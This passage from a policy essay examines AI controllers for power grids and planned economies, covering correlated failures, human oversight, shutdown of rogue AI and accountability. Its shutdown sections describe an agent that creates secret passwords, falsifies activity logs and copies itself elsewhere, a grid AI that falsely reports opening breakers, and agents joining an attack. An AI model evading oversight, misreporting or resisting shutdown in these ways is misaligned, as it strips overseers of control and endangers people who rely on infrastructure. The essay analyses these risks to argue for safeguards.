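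In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of models from three companies had an average correlation of 0.77, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means in perfect step. Among human forecasters the figure is typically 0.1 to 0.3. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found a correlation of 0.59 between different small models making rough numerical estimates, and 0.91 between separate answers from the same model. A standard formula turns this into the number of independent models that a group is worth:

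n / (1 + (n − 1) × correlation)

Thirty different models with a correlation of 0.59 are worth about 1.65 independent ones, and thirty copies of one model about 1.1.

If control failures had a correlation of 0.59, expected harm in the twenty regions would be about ten times as high as with independent controllers. Human control rooms with similar training would not be independent either. At a correlation of 0.2, which is typical for people, expected harm would be about four times as high as with independent controllers.

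These figures probably overstate the overlap between grid controllers. The studies gave every model the same question at the same moment, while twenty regions usually face different conditions. A shared weakness makes all the controllers fail together only if something triggers it everywhere at once, such as a heatwave or a software update. The controllers would also use solvers and safety checks that the models in these studies did not have. Even so, a beta factor of a few per cent looks too low for controllers built on today's language models, and a factor of about 6% is enough to double the expected harm.

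Shared tendencies can also matter outside tests. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) point to the 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in which hundreds of AI agents took part and few refused. They warn that near-identical agents "can fail as one".

General-purpose AI caused none of the three disasters below, though an AI controller could repeat much of what went wrong in each.

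### The Iberian blackout

Mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power at 12:33 on 28 April 2025. The blackout affected around 60 million people, according to heise online's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal followed unusual fluctuations*. Digital Substation reports that the grid had passed its N-1 checks that morning.

The problem was high voltage. Equipment stops working properly if voltage is too low and can be damaged if it is too high. Power plants hold voltage steady by supplying or absorbing reactive power, which flows back and forth without doing useful work. The *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, found no single root cause. Many Spanish wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output, whatever the voltage, and some conventional plants gave less voltage support than the rules required. Operators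 also had to switch reactors, which lower voltage, by hand, and at 12:32 only about 58% of Spain's reactor capacity was connected.

In the half hour before the blackout, operators had calmed two episodes of swinging power, partly by reducing the flow between Spain and France. This worked, but lightly loaded lines push voltage up. The collapse then took 27 seconds:

1. At 12:32:57 a transformer near Granada disconnected, cutting off 355 MW of generation. The plants behind it stopped absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose.
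2. From 12:33:16 the high voltage disconnected wind and solar plants across south-western Spain, which raised it further. By 12:33:18 Spain had lost about 2,500 MW, according to ESIG's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (2025).
3. At 12:33:19 the peninsula began to fall out of step with the rest of Europe, and automatic systems cut off customers.
4. At 12:33:21 protective devices disconnected the alternating-current lines to France.
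5. At 12:33:24 the Iberian system collapsed.

Engineers had designed the automatic power cuts to handle a shortage of supply. Cutting off customers helps balance supply and demand, but it also reduces the load on the lines, so it could not stop the voltage from rising.

The cascade spread so fast partly because many plants had similar weaknesses. ENTSO-E found that many protection settings broke the requirements or did not suit the grid's needs. Spain also let its 400 kV network run at up to 435 kV, compared with 420 kV in Portugal, which left little room before plants disconnected. The relays disconnected plants to protect them, and the combined disconnections brought down the grid. Twenty AI agents that had learned the same rule for protecting equipment could do the same.

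The rest of Europe had no significant disturbance, probably because the lines to France disconnected in time. Those lines then helped restore power. One was live again by 12:44, and a link from Morocco by 13:04, according to the first official timeline (ENTSO-E, 2025). Several Spanish hydroelectric plants also started without power from the grid, which is called a black start. Portugal's two black-start plants succeeded only at 16:11 and 17:26, after failed attempts. Operators finished restoring Portugal's transmission grid at 00:22 and Spain's at about 04:00.

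### The CrowdStrike update

According to The Hacker News (2024), a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of Windows computers around the world on 19 July 2024. Each computer crashed because it had received the same file, not because other computers had overloaded it.

CrowdStrike's software watches for attacks by comparing a computer's activity with a list of patterns. The company's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that a new kind of pattern had 21 fields, but the program supplied only 20 values to compare with them. In tests and in the first few updates, the 21st field accepted any value, so the program never tried to read the missing one. The July update required a specific value in that field, so the program tried to read a value that did not exist, and Windows crashed.

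The company had checked the update beforehand, but the checking program was also written for 21 values, so it could not catch the mistake. A simulation check that uses the same faulty data as a grid agent would miss the agent's mistake for the same reason.

CrowdStrike normally released new versions of its main software in stages, first to its own staff, then to early adopters, then to everyone. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) says customers could also choose to stay one or two versions behind. But lists of attack patterns had to keep up with new threats, so they skipped these stages.

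Mac and Linux machines were never at risk, and the company withdrew the update after 78 minutes, which protected Windows computers that had not yet received it. Customers still faced days of repairs to computers that had already crashed, and it took until 29 July for about 99% of the Windows machines to come back online.

A new version of a general-purpose model could reach every control room just as fast. A fault in it might be harder to diagnose, because the model could start giving slightly worse instructions without crashing.

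### China's grain quotas

Between 16.5 and 45 million people died in China's famine of 1959–61. Harvests had fallen, but Meng, Qian and Yared calculate in *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961* (2015) that the countryside as a whole still had enough food. After the state took its share of the 1959 harvest, rural areas kept about 2,300 calories per person per day, nearly three times what they needed to prevent mass deaths. But the food was in the wrong places, and death rates were higher in regions that grew more grain per person.

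Meng and colleagues blame part of this on how the state set its quotas. Officials fixed each region's quota in advance, based on harvests from two or more years earlier, and took a larger share from productive regions. They could not easily change a quota when the crop failed.

The paper illustrates this with two farming regions and a city, which each need 100 tons of food. One year in five, bad conditions cut both harvests by 20%. The state sets quotas that would give everyone about 134 tons on average:

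| Tons of food | Region A | Region B | City |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal harvest | 250 | 170 | 0 |
| Bad harvest | 200 | 136 | 0 |
| Taken or received every year | −106 | −29 | +134 |
| Left in a normal year | 144 | 141 | 134 |
| Left in a bad year | 94 | 107 | 134 |

In a bad year, the harvest falls furthest in Region A, the more productive region, but its quota stays the same. Its people starve even though the country has 336 tons, enough for 112 tons in each place.

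This was mainly a common-cause failure, because the same rigid rule applied in every region when harvests fell across much of the country. Hungry people then ate their seed grain and were too weak to work, so the harvest fell again in 1960.

The government did not respond systematically until the summer of 1960, after many of the deaths. It sent workers back to their villages and let families grow some of their own food. In 1961 it shipped large amounts of grain to the countryside, using up 30 million tons of reserves, and began to import more than it exported. It kept much the same quota system but cut the state's share of production from almost 30% in 1960 to about 10% by 1965.

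Meng and colleagues estimate that the quota system accounts for 32 to 43% of the deaths. They call the calculation crude, and it can't distinguish the harm done by taking too much grain from the harm done by sending relief too late. Politics also mattered. Leaders did not believe reports of poor harvests, and they did not reduce the quotas when the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, raised the possibility of famine in July 1959.

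AI could remove one cause of such a disaster, because a planner with satellite images would not have to wait a year to learn the size of a harvest. But Chinese planners also had reason to keep quotas fixed, since local officials could not lower a fixed quota by misreporting. A planner that adjusted quotas to each new report would respond faster but give officials more reason to lie. And if it used one model to forecast every province's harvest, an error in that model could make every quota too high in the same year.

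### The case for one controller

Separate controllers can fail where their areas meet. In Ohio in 2003, operators in neighbouring control rooms could see signs of trouble that FirstEnergy's operators could not. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* lists differences in how operators regulated voltage as one of the causes of the Iberian blackout. Digital Substation adds that local network operators could not see the output of small solar installations in real time, so nobody could predict how those installations would behave.

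A central controller with all this information might have detected that voltage was rising while many reactors were idle, and it could have connected them faster than operators working by hand. This is probably the best argument for central control of a grid, because the regions are physically connected whether or not their controllers communicate.

The advantage of separate controllers also looks smaller once they have to work together. In the twenty-region example, it would disappear if mismatches between the controllers blacked out the whole country about once a century.

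A shared model might also be more reliable, since its owner could spend twenty times as much on testing it. But to match the expected harm of twenty independent controllers, it could fail only about once in 1,700 years instead of once in 100, and no trial could run long enough to confirm that.

### What protection costs

Using different models in different regions is the obvious defence against a shared fault. Suppose ten of the twenty regions use one model and the rest use another. If the models never failed for the same reason, expected harm would fall from 4 to about 2. If they shared 40% of their failures, it would fall only to 2.8. Tieman and Markou found a similarly modest benefit when they chose groups of five language models for variety in how they produce answers. Under majority voting, these groups gave about 10% fewer wrong answers than other groups of similar ability.

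Regions that chose their own suppliers could still end up with the same one. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) note in *Load-Bearing* that investment in AI is concentrated in a handful of companies. A language model and a backup running conventional control software with its own meters would probably share fewer faults than two language models. The operator would have to pay for both systems, train staff on both and make every improvement twice.

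A grid can also prepare for islanding, which means splitting into parts that each balance their own supply and demand. Islanding limits cascades, but each island needs enough power plants of its own. Town B normally gets 300 of its 400 MW from outside, so to run alone it would need another 300 MW of local capacity that would sit idle for most of the year. An island also needs a controller that works without the rest of the country. Pendleton and colleagues point out that AI depends on the same power, water and telecommunications that it helps to run. If a region's controller were in a distant data centre, the region might be unable to restart after losing its phone lines, even with working power plants.

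Reserves can help regardless of what caused the failure. In the grain example, Region A falls only 6 tons short in a bad year, so a small local store would have prevented starvation. Covering two bad years in a row would take 12 tons. Grain spoils and spare power stations cost money, so planners are always tempted to keep less. China had reserves in 1959 but did not release them on a large scale until 1961, which suggests that some reserves should be under local control.

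Staged rollout is usually the cheapest of these defences. An operator could install a new model in one region, wait a week, then install it in three more. A fault that appeared quickly would affect one region instead of twenty. CrowdStrike adopted this approach for its pattern lists after the crash. When an update fixes a security hole, however, attackers can exploit the hole in regions that are still waiting. Old and new versions must also work together during the rollout.

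Waiting a week would not catch every fault. CrowdStrike's fault had been in its software since February 2024, and several updates succeeded before something triggered it. A grid model installed region by region in spring might not be tested by a heatwave until July, when every region would already be using it. The operator could keep a few regions on the previous version for a full year, but it would have to maintain two versions, and those regions would go without the improvements.

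## Whether people can step in and take control back

Keeping an older version of a model in a few regions helps only if someone notices the new version's faults and can still switch back. In the first seconds of an emergency, the main difficulty is reacting fast enough. After years, the staff may have forgotten how to run the system themselves, and after decades, the public may no longer have enough influence to insist on a change.

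### Approving actions in time

In April 2025, the Iberian grid collapsed 27 seconds after a transformer near Granada disconnected. Nobody could have read, checked and approved a proposed action in that time. In Ohio in 2003, about 36 minutes passed between the first and last of three major line failures, long enough for a person to have approved a power cut around Cleveland.

For the fastest events, people can only give approval in advance, as engineers do when they set a relay. This works if they foresee what will happen. The automatic power cuts in Spain and Portugal failed because engineers had designed them for a different problem. An AI might adapt better to an unexpected event, but Sharma and Pursiainen (2026) argue in *Resilience Meets Autonomy* that AI systems struggle with cascading failures and other crises that go beyond their training assumptions. They recommend limiting what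 AI in infrastructure may do on its own.

Slower events leave time to review any one proposal, but perhaps not all of them. Suppose an operator needs four minutes to check a switching order properly. If an agent proposes one order a minute, the operator must either check only a quarter of them or spend one minute on each.

### When nearly every proposal is right

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that designers automate whatever they can, then ask a person to watch the machine and take over if it fails. But even a motivated person cannot pay attention for much more than half an hour to a display on which little happens. Taking over also requires more skill than routine work, because something has already gone wrong. And if a computer makes the decisions because it can weigh more factors than a person can, the person cannot fully check those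 decisions in real time.

Later experiments support her doubts about watching. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to look for objects in cluttered pictures. Participants missed 7% of the objects when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one picture in a hundred contained one.

People also tend to accept wrong advice from a machine that is usually right. For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists classify breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

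| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the best group got most of these scans wrong. Operating a grid is different from reading scans, and AI support mostly helped the control-room operators in *Managing the unexpected*. Advice can therefore improve a person's decisions even if that person is poor at catching bad advice.

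Better AI makes the safeguard harder to maintain. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 proposals a year, and an operator catches 70% of the wrong ones but mistakenly rejects 2% of the right ones:

| Proposals that are right | Wrong ones caught | Right ones rejected | Share of rejections that are mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 70 of 100 | 198 | 74% |
| 99.9% | 7 of 10 | 200 | 97% |
| 99.99% | 0.7 of 1, on average | 200 | 99.7% |

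An operator whose objections are wrong 97% of the time will probably stop objecting, and managers will welcome this. A law requiring human oversight can't prevent it.

Requiring approval may still be worthwhile. If each mistaken rejection costs $5,000, the needless rejections by the operator in the second row cost about $1 million a year, and the operator prevents seven wrong actions in that time. That pays off if a wrong action costs more than about $143,000 on average. Most switching errors would cost less, but the blackout in town B cost $20 million. It would make sense to require approval only for actions that could do damage that serious, and to give the operator enough time to check them.

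Operators can also practise on fake proposals. Airports insert images of weapons into X-ray scans to keep screeners alert and measure how many they catch. A utility could do the same with dangerous switching orders, provided separate software stopped them from reaching the equipment.

### Lost skills and retired equipment

Bainbridge noticed that the first people to supervise an automated plant had usually run it by hand, and that their successors would lack this experience. If 8% of a grid's operators leave each year, only 43% of those who worked without AI will remain after ten years, and they will be out of practice.

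Some evidence suggests that skills can fade within months. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four Polish centres who had begun using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. In procedures without AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the AI arrived, but in only 22.4% in the three months after. The study was observational, so other changes at the centres may explain part of the fall.

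Employers have little reason to prevent this loss. Myerson (2026) points out in *An Economic Perspective on the Potential Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* that trained employees can demand higher pay, which gives firms another reason to invest in AI instead. He suggests that a society worried about losing human intelligence could tax AI to subsidise education. Similarly, a regulator could make grid utilities pay for manual training, since they gain little from it in an ordinary year.

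The equipment people need to take back control disappears too. A utility that has not used its local control panels for five years will want to stop maintaining them, and may reassign the staff who used to visit substations. The utility will also come to depend on the model's supplier. AI companies withdraw old models, sometimes before a cautious utility would have finished testing the replacement. And a utility that would need two years and $60 million to manage without its supplier can hardly refuse a large price rise.

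In their Carnegie paper, Pendleton and colleagues expect AI to gradually replace human workers in critical infrastructure, leaving people fewer chances to intervene or reverse course. They compare this with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet. Utilities have struggled with cyber threats ever since. They therefore urge governments and companies to add safeguards while AI is still spreading, because changing course later could be prohibitively expensive.

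AI and the grid also depend on each other, so a long blackout could disable the AI meant to end it. Suppose the model that restores a grid runs in a data centre with eight hours of fuel for its backup generators. Restoring Portugal's transmission grid took almost twelve hours in 2025, so such a data centre could have lost power before the work was finished. Utilities could buy more fuel or keep a simpler controller at each black-start plant, and they would need to test either fix with the outside power switched off.

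People would probably find it harder to take back control of an economy than of a grid. Markets depend on firms that know their suppliers, courts that handle commercial disputes and managers who are used to setting prices. Ending Soviet planning did not immediately give Russia a working market. Its official output fell by around 40% in the following years, though some of the lost output was of little use to anyone and the collapse of the state did much of the damage.

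### Cutting the power

If an AI did get out of control, people often assume that the authorities could turn off its electricity. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University paper, found that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could lawfully do this quickly. It describes six responses, from the most precise to the bluntest:

| Response | Who would act | Why it might fail |
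|---|---|---|
| Detect the problem | Developer or the firm using the AI | The AI hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely |
| Disconnect it and cancel its passwords | Developer or cloud provider | It has accounts that nobody knows about |
| Shut down the model | Developer | Copies are running on other companies' computers |
| Shut down the data centre | Data centre operator | The operator refuses or is unreachable |
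| Force others to cut its network links | Telecoms and internet companies | One missed link is enough |
| Cut its grid power | Utility, grid operator or government | Backup power takes over, or the AI uses computers abroad |

In the paper's example of how the earlier steps might fail, a mid-sized firm adapts a licensed model for commercial hacking work and runs it in rented data centre space. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities, and starts to extract payments. It creates extra passwords for itself and gives the firm false activity logs. The original developer cannot switch the adapted agent off because it has no control over it.

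If the companies involved would not act voluntarily, officials would have to go to court. Heatmap News' *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug* (2026) explains that electricity law has no provision for urgently disconnecting an industrial site. By the time a court ordered the disconnection, the agent might have copied itself elsewhere.

Colgan and colleagues identify five ways an order to cut an AI's power could fail. Officials might not know where the AI is running, which is harder to discover than where a developer trained it, because running a model takes much less computing power. Backup generators could keep it running, as they did for data centres that lost their grid connection in two recent events. The other obstacles include legal and institutional uncertainties, such as who has the authority to act. According to the paper, current policy proposals do little about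 these problems because they focus on who should decide to stop an AI and neglect how to carry out that decision.

The finding applies only to a moderately dangerous system on hardware that officials can identify. In a national emergency, officials might ignore the legal obstacles. The paper also acknowledges that, even with perfect laws, a power cut would probably fail against an agent that can move to new computers faster than anyone can find it.

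### If the AI also runs the grid

Several of these steps would become harder if the AI were running the power grid. A utility normally cuts off a large customer by sending commands through its control system, which the AI would operate. A compromised AI could ignore the command, or report that it had opened a breaker when it hadn't. Someone would need to go to the substation and open the breaker by hand, then confirm the result with a meter that the AI could not alter.

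Officials might also hesitate to switch off an AI that was balancing the electricity supply to millions of homes, particularly if the evidence against it was unclear. If there were a 5% chance that the AI was dangerous, and switching it off would certainly cause a day of blackouts, many officials would wait for more evidence. That would give a dangerous AI more time. If trained staff could take over within ten minutes without a blackout, officials could act on a suspicion.

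A data centre that runs the grid's controller needs backup generators to keep working in a blackout, but those generators would also keep a dangerous agent running if people cut the grid power to stop it. The operator would need a separate way to turn off the computers, outside the agent's control.

### Losing influence gradually

People could also lose control without any emergency. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that it could happen through small improvements in AI, each of which people have good reasons to adopt. Their argument has six steps:

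1. The economy, culture and the state serve people fairly well at present, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
2. People influence these systems deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, and also indirectly, because the systems need human work and thought.
3. If AI replaces that work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken, and the systems may drift away from what people want.
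4. Where a system already rewards harmful results, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. Trouble in one system makes the others worse, as when companies use their wealth to change the law.
6. People could eventually be unable to command resources or affect decisions, and might even struggle to stay alive.

The argument does not require any AI to seek power. 80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment* likewise argues that people could lose control even if developers prevented AI from scheming against them.

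The second step is plausible but easy to overstate, because a government that needs people may still treat them badly. A government that needs soldiers, workers and taxpayers has a reason to keep them reasonably content, and power station workers can go on strike. Governments funded by oil revenue can often give their citizens less attention. But the Chinese state depended almost entirely on farmers' labour in 1959, and it still took too much of their grain.

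A centrally planned economy run by AI would weaken both kinds of influence. The planner would need fewer workers, and if it also replaced prices, consumers could no longer redirect production by spending their money elsewhere. People could still vote, but they would have to judge a system that few of them understood and that supplied most of the figures about its own performance. The third step therefore applies more strongly to Sandbu's proposal than to the gradual automation of separate firms.

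People without jobs could still have an income if they owned shares in the companies that used AI, or received money from taxes on those companies. But people rely on courts and governments to protect what they own, and a government that no longer needed its citizens might stop doing so. This is a danger but far from certain, since democracies have protected many people who do not work, including pensioners.

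*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, finds that they assume AI will keep progressing without interruption while people lose power. This is a serious gap, because people who are losing their jobs and influence can still vote, protest and refuse to buy things. They might slow AI down well before the sixth step. But a country that fell behind its rivals as a result would be under pressure to resume AI development.

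The last step has the least support. People could lose much of their influence and still live comfortably, for example if AI systems continued to follow instructions from earlier generations. That would be a great loss of self-government, but it would not threaten anyone's survival. The earlier steps are enough to justify concern about reversibility, since each removes some of the means people have to take back control.

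### Larger organisations with fewer people in charge

Myerson raises a similar concern with a different argument. He divides workers into "networkers", who could do their jobs from home during the pandemic, and "caretakers", who had to be present to look after something local. AI threatens networkers most because they work by receiving information, applying what they know and sending out more information.

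Motors replaced muscles in the nineteenth century, while electric communication made human thinking more useful over long distances. Large organisations then hired many educated people to process information, and Myerson suggests that this growing middle class may have helped democracy to spread. AI could reverse the trend by making administration cheaper, which could produce larger organisations directed by fewer people. In Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model, AI can likewise shift control to headquarters.

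He concludes that AI could concentrate power globally and undermine political institutions unless countries strengthen their local foundations. For a national plan, this would mean keeping real budgets and powers in towns and regions. A mayor who runs the local water supply has staff, information and a reason to object when the national system makes a mistake. If the mayor only passes on complaints to a central AI, the town loses most of that protection.

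Myerson describes predictions about AI's social effects as informed speculation, which applies to this part of his argument too. Goldfarb argues that cheap AI could also move power the other way. Who owns the models will partly determine which effect is stronger.

### The dispute over handing over decisions

In November 2026, leading AI companies argued publicly about whether people should ever hand decisions to superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees believe humanity will do this, and in many cases should.

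Supporters of giving AI control compare it with self-driving cars. They say that once statistics show a computer drives more safely than a person, insisting on a human driver causes avoidable deaths. If AI could prevent disasters better than anyone else, refusing to give it control might be irrational or even unethical.

The article linked this view to earlier remarks by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In February he said that people would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI, although he has also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they make worse decisions. In a 2024 essay, he raised the possibility of an economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in people, perhaps using judgements derived from human values. That would come close to letting AI set the aims of an economic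 plan.

Executives at other companies objected. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that nobody should accept a "handover" of society to AI, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he wanted people to have agency over the future. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, had already criticised what he calls a silent consensus in the industry that machines will replace people as the main force in society. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) reports that he thinks people share this expectation because it seems inevitable, whether or not they like it.

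Amodei replied that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He said AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes, according to *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026). He compared AI rule with autocracy, which he said would be wrong even if it made decisions more efficiently. He distinguished governing a society from tasks such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, where he said more automation could save lives. He would still accept limits on automating tasks where AI threatened severe job losses or helped build new AI without enough human supervision.

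Amodei accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans about human control while building much the same products. Anthropic says that it trains its Claude models not to undermine human oversight. Axios stood by its report, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that Amodei had not addressed his earlier remarks.

OpenAI and Anthropic now both say people should stay in control, and both have proposed some restraint. On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Altman said the limits could rise as safety measures and human abilities improved. The same day, Amodei called for a "speed limit" on AI development and said Anthropic would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, according to Landymore (2026),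 in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*. Two weeks might be enough to find an obvious fault in a model, but it is too short to learn how the model would behave while running a power grid through a winter.

Amodei's distinction between governing and completing a task is useful, and roughly separates setting the aims from the other levels of delegation. But an AI that runs infrastructure can move from completing tasks to governing without anyone deciding that it should. Dispatching power plants is a task until there is a shortage, when the same program may have to choose whether households or factories lose power. Many separate tasks can also add up to governing. If AI allocates the steel, schedules the trains and drafts the budget, a parliament may keep all its legal powers but have few practical alternatives to the AI's proposals.

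An AI planner would be harder to test and withdraw than a self-driving car. Cars make millions of separate trips, so researchers can compare accident rates, and people can take the bus while a manufacturer withdraws a bad software update. A country has only one economy, and its worst crises are rare. Good results over ten ordinary years would be weak evidence of how the planner would handle a war or a famine, and by then people might be unable to do without it.

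### What a credible fallback needs

A plan to take back control is credible only if people have recently carried it out. An operator could run each region without AI for one shift a month. Suppose staff working by hand in town B would keep a larger safety margin by importing 250 MW instead of 300 MW. Local plants would supply the other 50 MW at an extra cost of $1,500 an hour, so twelve eight-hour shifts would cost $144,000 a year, much less than one $20 million blackout. The drills would carry some risk, and the operator should avoid holding them during a heatwave.

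Some drills should come without warning, because staff who have a week to prepare can hide what they have forgotten. They should also include failed phone lines, the loss of the AI's data centre and an agent that gives false reports. Kolasky's *From Code to Concrete* calls for stress tests of the infrastructure that AI depends on, to see whether one failed component could bring down others.

Manual operation needs its own equipment so that staff can read meters, open breakers and talk to power plants without going through the AI or its network. The grid also needs some spare capacity, since people working by hand can't run lines as close to their limits as an optimiser can. If an operator uses AI to send 20% more power through the existing lines and then lets demand grow to match, it may have no safe way to return to manual control.

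Delegated authority should have an expiry date. A legislature or regulator could let an AI run a region for two years, after which control would return to people unless somebody voted to renew the arrangement. Renewal should depend both on how the AI performed and on whether staff passed the latest drill. If the AI did well but the staff could not manage without it, extending its authority would make them more dependent on it.

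Expiry dates can become a formality if legislators won't vote to switch off the only system that works. Staggering the dates by region would help. In a country with twenty regions, a different region could return to manual control for a week each month. Every region would be tested in under two years, while the other nineteen kept running normally each time.

An economy is much harder to test this way. Firms cannot rebuild their links with suppliers for a week and then dissolve them again. To be able to abandon an AI plan, a government would probably have to leave part of every important industry permanently outside it, with its own managers, customers and prices. Those firms could expand if the plan failed. The government would also have to resist absorbing them whenever the planner calculated that it could use their resources more efficiently.

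## Who answers for the system's decisions

Even if a government exempts some firms from an AI plan, it can still make mistakes about the firms the plan covers. When a steelworks closes because the AI sent its energy elsewhere, the owner and workers will want to know why the AI did this and who will put it right.

In the earlier example of a shortage, the operator had to choose between cutting off 2,000 mostly business customers and 60,000 households. If an AI cut off the households and the cut turned out to be unnecessary, four things should follow:

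- **Explanation.** Someone tells the households why they lost power.
- **Contest.** The households can challenge the decision before somebody who has the power to overrule it.
- **Correction.** Someone restores the supply and changes the system so that it does not repeat the mistake.
- **Cost.** Someone other than the households pays for the damage.

A utility can compensate people for an AI's decision, explain the decision, or let people challenge it without doing the other two. For example, it could send €20 to every household the AI cut off without finding out why the AI did so, or give a full explanation to people who have no way to challenge the decision.

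In public life, someone must also be able to face consequences for a bad decision. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, use the political scientist Mark Bovens's definition of accountability. An official must explain and justify her conduct to a forum, such as a parliament or a court, which can question and judge her, and she may face consequences. An AI can write an explanation, but it has no job, savings or reputation to lose in the way an official does, so a person or an organisation has to be accountable for its decisions.

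### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias doubted that anyone could fairly do so. His 2004 paper *The responsibility gap* makes an argument with five premises:

1. It is fair to hold a person responsible for an outcome only if she had enough control over it. She must have known the relevant facts and been able to act differently.
2. With an ordinary machine, somebody has that control. The manual tells the operator what the machine will do, so the operator is responsible when it works as specified and the manufacturer is responsible when it does not.
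3. A machine that learns while it works changes its own behaviour, so nobody can write a complete manual. It also has to make some mistakes in order to learn.
4. People often cannot supervise such a machine, because it has more information than they do or works too fast. One of Matthias's examples is the computer controlling a nuclear power plant.
5. Society cannot do without these machines, because simpler programs cannot do the work.

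Matthias concluded that there will be some harms for which nobody can fairly be held responsible. He imagined a lift that learns an office tower's traffic patterns and one day strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, making him miss an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, and nobody in the building had told the lift to do it.

The third premise only partly fits today's general-purpose models. A model usually stays fixed between versions, so a utility can test the version it will use. But no test covers every situation, and nobody can write down in advance what the model will do in each one.

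Whether people are responsible for a system's errors when they can't predict each one depends on how much they have to know. Matthias rejected the reply that engineers can predict a machine's average performance, because an average doesn't rule out a particular error. He seems to have rejected it too quickly. A utility that knows one switching order in a thousand will be wrong can't tell which one, but it knows that some customers will lose power if it uses the system. It can fairly be held responsible for deciding that the risk was worth taking.

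The fifth premise is weak for a planned economy. Markets already allocate steel, so a government that hands the job to an AI does so by choice. For a power grid, the premise could become true over time, as the utility loses the staff and equipment it would need to run the grid without the AI.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also doubt that learning machines created the problem. Large bureaucracies have long caused harms to which many people contributed a little and for which nobody was clearly to blame. Political theorists call this the problem of many hands. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss a more relaxed view from Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, who point out that bridges sometimes collapse even though everybody took reasonable care. Society accepts this if the risk is as low as engineers can make it. The comparison is helpful, but there are not yet agreed standards of reasonable care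 for an AI that runs a grid, as there are for building a bridge.

### Responsibility for choosing to delegate

An obvious reply to Matthias is that somebody decided to use the machine. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026), which concerns agents that test computer systems by breaking into them, borrows a rule from the law on people who act for others. Whoever delegates authority to the agent stays responsible for its foreseeable actions and cannot pass all of that responsibility to the company that made the model or the tool.

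The word "foreseeable" leaves a gap, because the worst errors may be ones that nobody foresaw. Maximilian Kiener's *AI and Responsibility* (2024) tries to close this gap by dropping the requirement of control. Kiener starts from a well-known case in which a lorry driver runs over a child through no fault of his own. It would still be appalling if the driver shrugged and said the accident had nothing to do with him. The parents are entitled to ask him what happened and whether he took care.

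Kiener concludes from this that a person must answer for a harm if she helped to cause it and had a duty to guard against it, even if she did everything right. When an AI causes harm, this usually applies to many people, including the developers, testers, regulators and users. Adding more people does not reduce the responsibility of any of them. In Kiener's view, AI therefore creates too many responsible people rather than too few.

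This is a good account of who owes an explanation, but not of who pays. Kiener accepts that a blameless driver may have little more to say than that he did his best. A grid operator could give the same answer after every blackout. A legislature can separately require the operator to compensate customers, whether or not anyone was at fault. That would work even if Matthias were right about blame.

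Having many responsible people is also a practical problem, since each can pass a complaint on to the next. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) concludes that under current designs, responsibility for what AI agents do is neither clearly attributable nor enforceable. Responsibility is hardest to assign when agents trigger one another's actions, because the owner, the user who started the chain and the organisation that deployed the agents could each be responsible. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) warns that large numbers of agents could flood an economy with activity for which no entity is responsible.

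If one company's forecasting agent and another's repair-scheduling agent together leave a country short of power, each company can show that its own agent did its job. The simplest remedy is a law that names in advance one body to answer for the combined result and lets that body recover its losses from the companies.

Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, argues instead that some responsibility gaps are worth having. Some choices wrong somebody whatever one does, and leaving them to a machine could spare people the burden. An operator who has to decide which district loses power might well be grateful. But the households in that district would lose the person they could argue with, and for a decision by a public body, that loss seems to outweigh the operator's relief.

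### When the nearest operator takes the blame

When an automated system is involved in an accident, someone is usually blamed, often whoever was closest. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares that person to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. Blaming them protects the reputation of the technology and of the people who designed and managed it.

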